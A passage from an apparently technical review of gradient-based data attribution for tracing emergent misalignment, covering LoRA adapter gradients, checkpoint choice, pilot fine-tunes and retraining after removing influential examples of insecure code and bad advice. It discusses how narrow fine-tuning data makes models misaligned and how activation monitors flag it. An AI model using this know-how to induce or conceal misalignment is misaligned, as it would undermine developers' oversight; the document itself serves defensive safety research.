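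The same adapters gave 100% after Yu and colleagues made two changes. They scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens and replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct token. The usual gradient is 1 − p times the log-odds gradient, so it nearly vanishes on tokens that the model has learned to predict. Either change alone raised the figure to only 30% or 35%. The adapter gradients already contained the information, but the other tokens had obscured it. This problem is probably smaller for bad advice than for insecure code, because the harm in bad advice is spread over more of the text.

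### An adapter trained on other data or placed elsewhere

Suppose instead that the gradients come from a rank-one adapter with vectors b′ and a′, while the misalignment direction is b aᵀ. Let p be the cosine between b and b′, and q the cosine between a and a′. The share of the misalignment direction's squared length that lies in the adapter's tangent space is

1 − (1 − p²)(1 − q²)

The share is 7% when q = 0 and p = 0.27, the largest whitened cosine that Drake and Eberstadt found between datasets. If both vectors are unrelated to the misalignment direction, the share is typically about 0.05% in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and about 1.6% for an unrelated rank-32 adapter.

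The share is zero for an adapter on a different matrix, since the two have no weights in common. For example, a backward pass that stops after the last four blocks of a 48-layer model computes no gradients for layer 24, where Epifano's rank-one adapter was. The ranking might still be right, because layers add to the same residual stream, and an example that pushes one layer's output towards harmful answers may push neighbouring layers' outputs in a similar way. But the ranking would then depend on a correlation between layers, which would need to be checked.

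Some evidence suggests that adapter gradients and full gradients can rank examples very differently. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small model to predict similarities between adapter gradients. They excluded from their comparison a rival method that estimates full-gradient influence, because its scores agreed too poorly with the adapter scores. That method uses a smaller proxy model, which may cause some of the mismatch.

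The sceptical reading applies when the adapter or layer is unrelated to where the misalignment happened. Gradients on a fresh adapter are noisy, but a higher rank reduces the noise. Gradients on an adapter that caused the misalignment include the misalignment coordinate exactly, so the earlier worry about Paulo and colleagues' adapter-only features applies only to adapters that didn't cause it. Someone investigating a fully fine-tuned model could first train an adapter on the suspect data, check that it also makes the model misaligned, and take gradients on that adapter. This assumes that adapter training and full fine-tuning misalign the model in similar ways, and the evidence on that is mixed.

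### How the split between B and A changes the ranking

Having the right adapter doesn't settle the ranking, because the same update can be split between B and A in different ways. Multiplying B by 4 and dividing A by 4 leaves BA, and so the model, unchanged. But ∇A becomes four times as long and ∇B becomes a quarter as long. In an inner product between a training gradient and a target gradient, the A part grows by a factor of 16 and the B part shrinks by a factor of 16. Their relative weight shifts by a factor of 256, which can easily reverse a ranking:

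| | B part | A part | Score | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 16.6 |
| Example 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 80.1 |

Cosine similarity doesn't fix this because it normalises the whole gradient, which leaves the balance between the A and B parts unchanged. That balance matters because the B part compares the output derivatives in full and the A part compares the inputs in full.

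Kim tested the effect of such rescalings on six trained adapters, three for classifying sentiment and three for recognising paraphrases. None of the predictions changed. Kim then listed the 12 rank components with the largest gradients before and after each rescaling. The median overlap between the two lists was 42% for the sentiment adapters and 33% for the paraphrase adapters. Rescaling also moved some examples across a threshold for gradient length, a median of 8% for the sentiment adapters and 15% for the paraphrase adapters. Kim chose the rescalings deliberately. The tests measured gradient sizes rather than attribution scores, but the same algebra applies to both.

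LoRA's two factors also differ in size even without rescaling, because B starts at zero and A doesn't. Kim notes that gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves the difference between the squared lengths of two paired factors. For LoRA, this would keep A longer than B throughout training and give extra weight to the B part of the gradient, which is proportional to A. Real optimisers don't follow this rule exactly, but two adapters that reach the same update from different starting scales could still produce different rankings of the training examples.

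The simplest remedy is to balance the factors before taking gradients, by multiplying B by √(‖A‖/‖B‖) and dividing A by the same number. Balancing each rank component this way made the lists of 12 agree completely again for all six adapters. Another of Kim's remedies multiplies each factor's gradient length by the factor's own length, which cancels the scale.

Neither remedy is enough when the rank is above one. The adapter can then also be rewritten as BM and M⁻¹A, where M is any invertible r by r matrix, and this mixes the rank components. Kim's quotient score handles the general case by measuring the length of the tangent-space projection, which depends only on the product BA. The same idea gives an inner product for attribution. For a rank-one adapter with b and a scaled to length one, and with G′ as the target gradient, it is

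score = (Ga) · (G′a) + (Gᵀb) · (G′ᵀb) − (bᵀGa)(bᵀG′a)

The last term avoids double-counting the coordinate, which appears in both adapter gradients. The formula requires a non-zero b, so it doesn't work for a fresh adapter.

The coordinate bᵀGa avoids the problem because the 4 and the 1/4 cancel. Influence functions with little regularisation mostly avoid it too, because the inverse curvature undoes the rescaling. These methods make the score independent of an arbitrary choice, but they don't make it a good predictor of misalignment.

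### Selecting weight matrices instead of projecting

A team without room to store whole gradients could also keep exact gradients for a few well-chosen weight matrices. Hinterleitner and colleagues compared this with random projection on a model with 113 matrices, using the earlier test of matching rewritten examples to their originals. The full gradient scored 99.3% on paraphrases but only 21.8% on model-written answers, close to guessing.

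They built their subset greedily, adding at each step the matrix that most improved accuracy. The inner product over several matrices is the sum of the inner products for each matrix, so they could compute one number per matrix for each pair of examples and then test any combination by adding those numbers. This took about four hours, compared with more than 900 for the random projections.

The greedy subset reached 99.8% accuracy on paraphrases with less than 5% of the parameters, and about 36% on model-written answers. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly on paraphrases, even at 1% of the size, so it also reproduced its mistakes. Some matrices seem to make the full gradient worse at this task. On model-written answers, single matrices averaged 25.6% accuracy for the gate projections in the feed-forward layers and 25.5% for the attention queries,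 but 20.8% for the keys and 19.8% for the values.

The 36% is probably somewhat too high, because the greedy search optimised accuracy on the same queries used to measure it. A more serious limitation is that retrieving the original example doesn't test influence. Hinterleitner and colleagues call retrieval a necessary condition, arguing that a feature that can't pick out the original from similar examples can't rank influence reliably. That is reasonable for paraphrases, but when the model writes a new answer, the original may not be the candidate that influenced it most, and a good attribution method might correctly rank another one higher. The 988 examples were also only a small part of the fine-tuning data. Retraining without the original would show how much it influenced the answer.

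Passing the test isn't strong evidence either, since a feature can pass by matching topic and wording. Kachler and colleagues' tests on harmful data have a similar weakness. Adapter gradients did well at finding 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000, but the reference examples that defined the target were toxic too. Matrices selected for recognising paraphrases could be the wrong ones for tracing emergent misalignment, where the training examples look very different from the harmful answers.

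### Which layers carry the signal

The studies disagree about which layers work best. On model-written answers, Hinterleitner and colleagues got the best retrieval from the first and last layers and the worst from the middle. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found that middle attention layers worked better than the embedding layer, which an influential 2022 paper had recommended.

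Vitel and Chhabra's evidence is stronger because they retrained their models. They added noise to eight language-classification datasets and fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They then scored the examples separately with the embedding layer, four groups of attention layers and the classification head. For each set of scores, they removed the 30% of examples scored as most harmful and trained again, repeating this with ten random seeds.

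Mislabelled examples are easier to find than the causes of emergent misalignment. In one experiment in Nautiyal's *Traceprop*, the length of an example's gradient alone detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.79, and attribution scoring added nothing. Vitel and Chhabra's result therefore gives only a weak reason to prefer middle layers. Epifano's adapter shows that a middle layer can cause misalignment, but it doesn't rule out other layers.

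Gradient size is a poor guide to where the signal is. Zhang, He and colleagues measured how much gradient a fresh adapter would receive in each of 252 matrices of Qwen3-8B. A single matrix, the feed-forward down-projection in layer 6, accounted for 15% to 18% of the total squared gradient norm. It dominated on all four datasets and before any fine-tuning, so its dominance comes from the model, not the training data. Training an adapter on that matrix alone beat ordinary LoRA on average, but nobody seems to have tested whether misalignment passes through it.

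Such a matrix can dominate attribution. Suppose it holds 16% of the squared length of both the training gradient and the target gradient, and the two have a cosine of 0.2 there because of shared style. It adds 0.032 to the overall cosine. An average matrix holds about 0.33% of the squared length, so even a cosine of 0.3 due to misalignment adds only 0.001. Scaling each matrix's gradient to the same length before adding would remove this imbalance. Vitel and Chhabra instead rank the examples separately in each layer and add up the ranks, which often worked better than averaging the scores. Both methods still dilute a direction that lies in only one of 252 matrices.

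A team could also learn how much weight to give each part of the model. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image generator with LoRA, divided the adapter weights into 128 groups and measured how well each group predicted the results of retraining. Accuracy varied widely, and some groups contributed almost nothing. Different groups were best at tracing an image's subject, its style and its background. If language models separate style from misalignment in the same way, choosing the right layers could remove much of the shared style that distorts full-gradient rankings.

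However, the method for learning the weights may not suit emergent misalignment. It treats the top examples from an existing attribution method as correct and increases the weight of the groups that give those examples high scores. If the existing method's ranking mostly reflects style, the learned weights will probably reinforce that bias.

Sometimes no choice of layers helps. When Nautiyal used LoRA to fine-tune a pretrained model on a task it could already partly do, every attribution method gave a signal near zero. Nautiyal's explanation is that such a model barely depends on any single example. A similar problem could arise with 6,000 interchangeable pieces of insecure code, even though the misaligned behaviour is new to the model.

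A developer with a misaligned model can choose layers more directly, without retraining, by undoing the fine-tuning update in one layer at a time and measuring how much misalignment remains. If undoing a layer's update removes much of the misalignment, that layer's gradients are worth keeping. If no single layer makes much difference, the misalignment may be spread across layers or duplicated in several of them, and leaving any out would be risky.

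## How the signal depends on the model's stage of training

After picking the right layers, a developer still has to choose which saved version of the model to take gradients from. A gradient describes how training on an example would change the model in its current state, so the same insecure code can push hard towards misalignment at the start of fine-tuning and slightly away from it at the end.

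### What a score means after convergence

Suppose three training examples affect a model only along the misalignment direction. Let d be the distance the model has moved along it, and let the examples' losses be ½(d − 1)², ½(d − 2)² and ½(d − 3)². Each example's coordinate is the slope of its loss, and a negative value again means the example pushes the model towards misalignment. Training on all three stops at d = 2.

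| Example | Start (d = 0) | Halfway (d = 1) | Converged (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | −2 | −1 | 0 |

By the end of training, A appears to oppose misalignment, although training on A alone would move the model one unit towards it. The final coordinates predict what happens if the developer removes one example and retrains. Without A the model moves further, to 2.5, and without C it stops at 1.5. But the coordinates don't show that removing all three examples would prevent the misalignment.

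The same thing happens in any rank-one adapter that has converged. Let Ḡ be the average gradient over the training examples and s the adapter's scale factor. At convergence, no small change to b lowers the average loss, so sḠa = 0. Multiplying by bᵀ gives

bᵀḠa = 0

The coordinates therefore average to zero, even if every example pushed towards misalignment at the start. They can still rank the examples, but they no longer measure how much each one contributed in total. In real runs the average is a little below zero, because training usually stops before full convergence and weight decay keeps pulling the adapter back towards zero.

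The argument applies beyond b aᵀ. At convergence the average gradient on the adapter's weights is zero, so its inner product with any target gradient is zero.

The three examples keep the same order throughout the table only because their losses are equally curved. An example with a more sharply curved loss could push the model hardest at first, then push it hardest the other way once the model passes that loss's minimum. Summing each example's coordinates over the whole run avoids relying on one moment, but the sum depends on when training stops. After convergence, A's pushes away from misalignment and C's pushes towards it cancel, so their sums keep growing although the model no longer moves.

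The derivation of influence functions assumes a converged model, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that they may work poorly without one. But when *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested several methods over the course of fine-tuning, influence functions were still poor and unstable as the model converged, while comparing activations worked well throughout. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) proposes tracking an example's effect through the training run instead, because the final weights alone don't show when the example mattered.

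### Why confident predictions leave small gradients

Training also changes which tokens dominate an example's gradient, because the usual cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The factor comes from the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for a token, which is

- p − 1 for the correct token
- pᵢ for any other token i

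Both are 1 − p times the derivatives of the negative log-odds, which are −1 and pᵢ/(1 − p).

Suppose the token that opens a security hole has a probability of 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.99 afterwards. The factor 1 − p falls from 0.8 to 0.01, so the token has one-eightieth of its earlier weight. An arbitrary variable name that the final model still predicts with a probability of only 0.3 has a factor of 0.7, which gives it 70 times the weight of the token that opens the hole.

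The log-odds loss removes this factor. Yu and colleagues prove that its gradient with respect to the raw scores always has a length between 1 and √2, however confident the model is. The loss restores the size of a learned token's gradient but not the direction it had earlier in training. It gives full weight even to easily predicted tokens, such as closing brackets, which may be why Yu and colleagues got much better results when they also kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens.

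Their main tests used invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it. Across six attribution methods, the two changes together raised the share of relevant documents retrieved by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one case, switching to log-odds moved a relevant document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. Using earlier versions of the model was not enough by itself. With the usual loss, two methods that combined eight checkpoints (saved versions of the model) retrieved less than 35% of the relevant documents.

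The correction also improved results in a retraining test on a separate benchmark of factual questions. Retraining the model without the documents that TRAK ranked highest cut its accuracy by 8% when the ranking used the original scores and by 40% when it used log-odds. For plain inner products, the two changes together raised the drop from 7% to 23%.

It is unclear how much of this applies to emergent misalignment. A fact has a one-token answer that a few tokens in the right document state, but no token in insecure code states that the model should praise Nazis. Redundancy is also a problem. TRAK's recall fell from about 90% with one document per fact to below 10% with 50, and the developer's 6,000 examples may all teach the same thing. Yu and colleagues list emergent misalignment among the uses where document-level scores call for caution.

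### Insecure code before and after fine-tuning

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the effect of the model's training stage. They scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were to those of a misaligned model's harmful answers. If gradients connect the training data to the behaviour, the insecure examples should score higher.

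The experiment used versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B that other researchers had already fine-tuned on the insecure code. The targets were each model's answers to questions unrelated to code, limited to those that a Claude model judged clearly misaligned. An example's score was its average similarity to these answers.

The features took very little compute. Reddy and colleagues used gradients from only the last four transformer blocks, compressed each layer's gradient with LoRIF's rank-one truncation, and left out the curvature correction. They chose four blocks because this worked well in a test on mathematics problems, where it cut computing time by 92%, so nothing in the design was specific to misalignment.

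They then repeated the scoring with both models from before the insecure-code fine-tuning, and with each model's gradients compared against the other model's harmful answers. The table gives the AUC for ranking insecure examples above secure ones.

| Model used for gradients | Source of harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
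| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

With Mistral's own answers as targets, the AUC rose from slightly worse than chance to 0.865. This is a clear success for low-compute gradients, since the sceptical reading implies a value near 0.5 for features this heavily compressed. The change was much smaller for Qwen.

An AUC of 0.247 means that a random insecure example outscores a random secure one only about a quarter of the time. The features separate the two kinds of code fairly well but rank them in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.753, which is higher than the AUC for Qwen with its own answers. A developer who removed the highest-scoring examples would mostly delete secure code, and without labels would have no way of knowing to reverse the ranking.

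In all four rows, fine-tuning moved the AUC further from 0.5. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the connection between insecure code and harmful answers doesn't appear in gradients until the model is misaligned. That conclusion fits Mistral better than Qwen, which had an AUC of 0.552 before fine-tuning. With 6,000 examples of each kind, chance variation in the AUC is only about 0.005, so Qwen's score reflects some real difference between the two kinds of code. In smaller untuned Qwen coding models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, so the untuned 14B model separated the two kinds of code almost as well as the misaligned 32B one.

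The AUC may also partly measure whether a model has already seen an example, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. As training converges, the insecure examples' inner products with a target should average close to zero, at least for the weights that were trained. Nothing forces the secure examples' average towards zero, so the AUC will be high if that average is negative and low if it is positive. This could explain why fine-tuning always strengthened the separation but didn't always rank the insecure code higher. Scoring insecure examples that the model hadn't trained on, such as the 600 that Schreiber and Goldstein held back, would test this.

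The targets may also have contributed to the reversal. Reddy and colleagues didn't subtract the gradients of harmless answers, so differences in length or style between Qwen's and Mistral's answers could affect the scores.

Even the 0.865 doesn't solve the developer's problem, because the experiment doesn't test whether gradients can tell which insecure examples did the most damage.

### An untuned model that was good enough

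In the same paper, Reddy and colleagues also found gradients from a small untuned model useful for filtering fine-tuning data. Tulu 3 is a widely used collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, most of which look harmless. They computed gradients for all of them with Qwen3-0.6B, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then compared these with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset and removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples most similar to the unsafe answers.

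In models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, training on the filtered data instead of all of it lowered the rate of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts from 48% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing data at random brought no real improvement.

This looks inconsistent with the insecure-code results, where an untuned model of about the same size had an AUC of 0.507. Reddy and colleagues explain this by a difference between the two tasks. Insecure code is only indirectly connected to harmful answers on other topics, and detecting that connection probably depends more on the particular model and its stage of training. General damage to safety involves a more direct connection, so an untuned model can detect it and the result carries over to other models.

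The removed data supports this. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets built around harmful requests, twice the overall rate, and only 8% of one mathematics subset. Many of the removed examples therefore shared a subject with the targets, even when the assistant refused. Insecure code does not share a subject with an answer about revenge.

### When the model learns the direction

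If an untuned model doesn't show the connection, it matters when in training the connection appears. The movement along the direction and the harmful behaviour may start at different points, so each needs to be timed.

Misalignment can emerge after a model has learned most of its fine-tuning task. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code for about 40 steps and saved a checkpoint every few steps. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 8, when the runs had learned 93% and 100% of the insecure-coding task. Alignment then worsened sharply in one of them. In the other five runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came between steps 12 and 36. On medical data, misalignment was harder to separate from learning the task.

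"Last safe checkpoint" here means the last one that did not differ statistically significantly from a model trained on secure code. Misalignment could have been growing undetected for some time before that, so these results are better evidence that it appears late than that it appears abruptly.

Zhang and colleagues found a smoother pattern, in which misalignment usually grew logarithmically as the training loss fell. Misalignment could still seem to emerge late in training. If each halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, going from 0.2 to 0.1 adds as much as going from 2 to 1, even though the loss falls by only a tenth as much.

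Activations seem to shift before behaviour changes. Nghiem and colleagues tracked their seven traits every ten steps and trained a monitor to predict the misalignment rate from them. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where misalignment passed 6%. Under full fine-tuning, the shift had levelled off by step 10, so its size no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed.

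The evidence for an abrupt turn in the weights is weaker. Turner and coauthors reported one, but Rao and colleagues could not reproduce a turn that matched the behaviour. They also found only an isolated spike in gradient length, around step 200, which they consider spurious. The direction probably builds up gradually, and the behaviour can look sudden because it becomes measurable only after the model has moved far enough along it.

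Even a gradual change can make an example matter more at one time than at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small linear network on the features of animals and plants. Early on, the example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn. Retraining without "dog" confirmed that its influence had changed sign. In another test, removing an example for a short part of training had the largest effect when its estimated influence peaked.

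They found similar shifts in influence between tokens in language models, but didn't study misalignment. If fine-tuning on insecure code has comparable stages, an early checkpoint would mostly show which examples teach insecure coding, and a later one would show which examples make the model misaligned.

### Pilot fine-tunes

Someone who wants to screen data before training has no fine-tuned model to take gradients from. The usual answer is a pilot fine-tune, often called a warmup, in which a model trains briefly on a random sample of the data. Xia and colleagues trained on 5% of their data for four epochs (passes over the sample) before computing gradients for all of it. They then selected the best 5% for three benchmarks and trained Llama-2-7B on it:

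| Gradients used to select the data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 46.0 |
| Untuned model | 46.2 |
| After a pilot on 5% of the data | 49.3 |
| After a pilot on 25% | 49.9 |
| After training on all of it | 50.5 |

Without a pilot, selecting data by gradients was barely better than selecting it at random. Gradients from the chat version of the model also scored 46.2, so general instruction training did not replace training on the data being selected from. The comparison slightly exaggerates the benefit of the pilot, because the untuned models had no optimiser history, so Xia and colleagues had to use a simpler score for them.

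Pilot training runs are still common. *GradientSpace* (2025) also uses 5% of the data for its pilot. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) loads the same pilot adapter at every later stage, because part of the gradient is zero on a newly initialized adapter.

These pilots are used to select or cluster ordinary training data, but a pilot for emergent misalignment would probably have to be longer. In Schreiber and Goldstein's set-up, 5% of the data is 270 examples, or about two training steps. Repeating them four times takes about eight steps, at which point DeepSeek was still aligned and the other models were several steps away from misalignment. A model at that stage would produce hardly any harmful answers for the developer to use as targets, and its gradients might not show the connection either. The pilot therefore needs to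 run until the model is measurably misaligned, which for a few thousand examples may mean doing most of the fine-tuning.

A random sample also won't work if the harmful examples are rare. If a million examples include 50 harmful ones, a 5% sample would contain about two or three of them, which is probably too few to misalign the pilot model. The developer would have to run the pilot on the most suspicious part of the data, such as a single source or topic.

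The choice of checkpoint within the pilot matters too. Xia and colleagues scored 47.8 with one checkpoint and 49.3 with four. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives more weight to checkpoints before convergence, on the grounds that their gradients are more informative. For emergent misalignment, the most promising checkpoints are probably from when misalignment is rising, after the model has begun to connect the data with harmful behaviour but before the gradients shrink. Nobody seems to have tested this by retraining.

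Rankings from nearby checkpoints are similar but not interchangeable. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, compared training gradients from step 80 of a pilot with target gradients from step 120. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with one computed entirely at step 120. But 10% to 22% of the examples in the top tenth, the group a developer would remove, were different. Recomputing the gradients for only the highest-ranked 30% of examples recovered the correct top tenth in every setting. Rankings from earlier in the pilot were less stable.

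Screening with activations may make a pilot unnecessary, since Nadaf's persona subspace and Kowal and colleagues' vector filter need only the original model. But the vector filter did badly on the flawed mathematics data, where the harm isn't visible in the text, and a pilot would be most useful in such cases.

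## What happens when examples picked by cheap gradient features are removed

The most direct test of gradient features that take little compute is to remove the examples they rank highest and train again. Paulo and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment with adapter-only, randomly projected features, and the rankings predicted which examples mattered. But removing the top-ranked examples lowered misalignment only a little, and in other studies it often worked no better than removing random ones. Either the features fail to capture what matters, or the examples are so redundant that deleting the top-ranked ones would achieve little even if the ranking were perfect. I think redundancy explains most of the weak effect, although nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question.

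### Filtering bad advice by influence

Paulo and colleagues used three datasets of harmful advice, about cars, careers and education. They trained mostly the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from each, using rank-32 adapters on every linear layer and one pass over the data. A judge model scored each answer to the 44 test questions from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned.

They ranked the examples by the cosine between gradients projected to 256 numbers per module, and separately by EK-FAC. They then removed a fifth of the data and trained 12 new models, from four initialisations and three shuffles. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. The results for career advice, with influence functions as the gradient method, were:

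| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

All 5,900 examples are bad advice, so this is the developer's problem.

The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on small selections. With 5% of the data, or 295 examples, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on the selection, and a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. Training on 295 examples takes about 18 steps at their batch size of 16, so a pilot on 5% of the data might be long enough for bad-advice datasets, though probably not for insecure code.

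They also sorted the data by score into ten groups and trained on each group alone. Training on the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. The groups in between followed the predicted order with some exceptions, so the scores were informative across the whole dataset.

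Example length, training loss, and the smaller number of training steps do not explain these results. Ranking examples by length or loss predicted almost nothing, and repeating the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant barely changed the results.

A third explanation is partly right, in that some low-scoring examples may be poor at teaching bad advice in general. Training on the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad answers within the narrow domain, from about 95% to just under 80%. The examples are consistent with this. One of the highest-scoring answers recommends explaining a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, while a answer among the lowest-scoring suggests a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but not very malicious.

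Still, blatancy is only part of the explanation. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for properties such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential harm. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence did.

The choice of test questions mattered little. A target built from one category of questions, such as medical emergencies, also ranked examples well for the others, such as questions about the model's worldview. This would happen if harmful answers on different subjects share a direction, but it would also happen if some of the advice were worse than the rest, so it is only weak evidence for a single direction.

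### How much the compression cost

EK-FAC did only slightly better than the projected cosine. EK-FAC probably used uncompressed adapter gradients here, as it does in Quirke and colleagues' tests of the same library. If so, the two methods differed in both curvature weighting and projection, and the small gap means that projection can have done little harm unless curvature weighting made EK-FAC worse.

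Scores from different seeds of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. This is some evidence that the adapter restriction doesn't make the rankings mostly reflect the random starting point of the adapter's A matrix, since such rankings would have changed much more between seeds. Rankings based on style would also be stable, but they wouldn't predict the results of retraining as well as these do.

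So restricting gradients to the adapters and also randomly projecting them didn't erase the signal in these models. This is good evidence against the strongest sceptical reading, that features reduced this much should be close to useless. The geometry also predicts this result for adapters that caused the misalignment.

Paulo and colleagues didn't compute gradients on the full weights, so they couldn't measure what the adapter gradients missed. Their adapter had rank 32, not rank one, and they never measured a misalignment direction. Their scores could have worked by capturing many small effects spread over the network. The experiment therefore shows that adapter gradients can predict misalignment, but not that they do so by detecting one direction.

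### The harmfulness classifier

WildGuard classified every bad-advice example as harmful, but its log-probabilities could still be used to rank them. This ranking put the ten groups in the right order, usually with smaller differences between groups than the influence scores gave. It worked less well than the influence scores for choosing which fifth of the examples to remove.

The comparison on mixed data, half good advice and half bad, is harder to interpret. Paulo and colleagues write that WildGuard changed the misalignment rate as effectively as EK-FAC, but also that EK-FAC filtered the data better. Their retraining results support a small advantage for EK-FAC. When they removed each method's top 20%, all of the examples WildGuard chose were bad advice, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's. The models still had slightly lower misalignment rates after EK-FAC's removals, presumably because the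 bad examples it chose were more damaging. Models trained on only the 20% that either method ranked safest didn't become misaligned at all.

For a developer with both good and bad data, the classifier is about as useful as gradient scores and much simpler. Gradient scores have a clearer advantage when all of the data is bad.

### Scores from another model

Filtering a larger model's data with gradients from a small model would save a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues tested how well this works, using the projected cosine on ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. As expected, when they used each model's own scores, removing the most influential fifth of the examples always left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth.

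But different models' scores often ranked the examples differently. On car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, well below the agreement between seeds. On career and education advice, some correlations were negative. When the researchers retrained OLMo on data filtered with another model's scores, the effects were usually smaller than with its own. Scores from a model in the same family didn't reliably produce larger effects either. For example, filtering the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5's data with the 14-billion-parameter version's scores had only about half the effect of filtering with its own.

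So influence probably doesn't just measure how bad the advice is, since the advice is equally bad whichever model is trained on it. This fits the earlier evidence that a misalignment direction should come from the model being investigated.

### Habits that survive deletion

Rosser and Lee's attempt to filter out ordinary chatbot habits was much less successful. They took a version of OLMo 3 7B from before its instruction training and trained a rank-64 adapter on about 25,000 examples of the instruction data. They chose seven behaviours that changed after this training, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a probe, shifts in activations and a language model judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

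Refusal was the only behavior that generally fell more after removing the picked examples than after removing random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data didn't stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Even stripping the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers that used bold.

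Rosser and Lee's best explanation is that the training elicited these habits rather than taught them. The starting model had already seen a lot of assistant-style text, so almost any chat data could move it into the role of an assistant, along with the usual habits. Training on only coding problems or only reasoning problems also produced most of the habits, which supports this explanation. Refusal, the one behaviour that deletion could reduce, didn't increase at all in these runs. Deletion worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model, which had seen less assistant-style text.

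Emergent misalignment could have the same problem. If fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model already has, as Nadaf's experiments suggest, many different examples could strengthen it.

Rosser and Lee used the mixture of financial advice and ordinary chats described earlier to check whether their methods worked when the bad source was known. The judge and the probe passed easily, but EK-FAC, the gradient method, beat random removal by only 1.8 percentage points. With 800 answers per condition, that difference is about one standard error, so the check provides little evidence that EK-FAC worked.

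This conflicts with Paulo and colleagues' results, and their contrastive target may explain part of the difference. The number of bad examples left in the data probably matters too. EK-FAC missed 1,751 of the 6,000 bad examples, and a few hundred can be enough to misalign a model. But the activation method missed more and still did better, so the number left can't fully explain why EK-FAC did worse.

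### Why deletion changes so little

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) points out that attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data. This works for behaviours that depend on a few examples, but if any large enough subset can cause the behaviour, removing a few examples does nothing and every example looks unimportant. Adding up the individual scores doesn't help. Quirke and colleagues note that their library's methods assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of removing its members. Redundancy breaks this assumption, because each of 5,900 interchangeable examples could have an effect close to zero even though removing all of them would prevent the misalignment.

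The bad-advice results fit a slightly different account, in which misalignment depends on the average example rather than the number of examples. The earlier model with three losses behaves this way, so removing examples at random makes no difference on average in that model.

This account also predicts roughly how large the effects should be. Suppose the ten groups differ from a random tenth by evenly spaced amounts, from −20 to +20 points. The two most influential groups then contribute +20 and +15.6. Without them, the average of the other eight is

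−(20 + 15.6)/8 ≈ −4.4 points

Paulo and colleagues observed a drop of about 5 points. A modest effect is therefore compatible with large differences between examples. But the predicted rise from removing the two least influential groups is 4.4 points, and the observed rise was almost 10, so the account is at best approximate.

Epifano's experiments with a rank-one adapter support it more directly. Epifano selected a random 10%, 25% or 50% of the bad medical answers and either deleted those examples or replaced the answers with correct ones. The last column shows what the misalignment rate would be if it fell from 28.5% in proportion to the share of bad answers among the medical examples.

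| Bad answers changed | After deletion | After replacement | Predicted for replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% | 25.7% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% | 14.3% |

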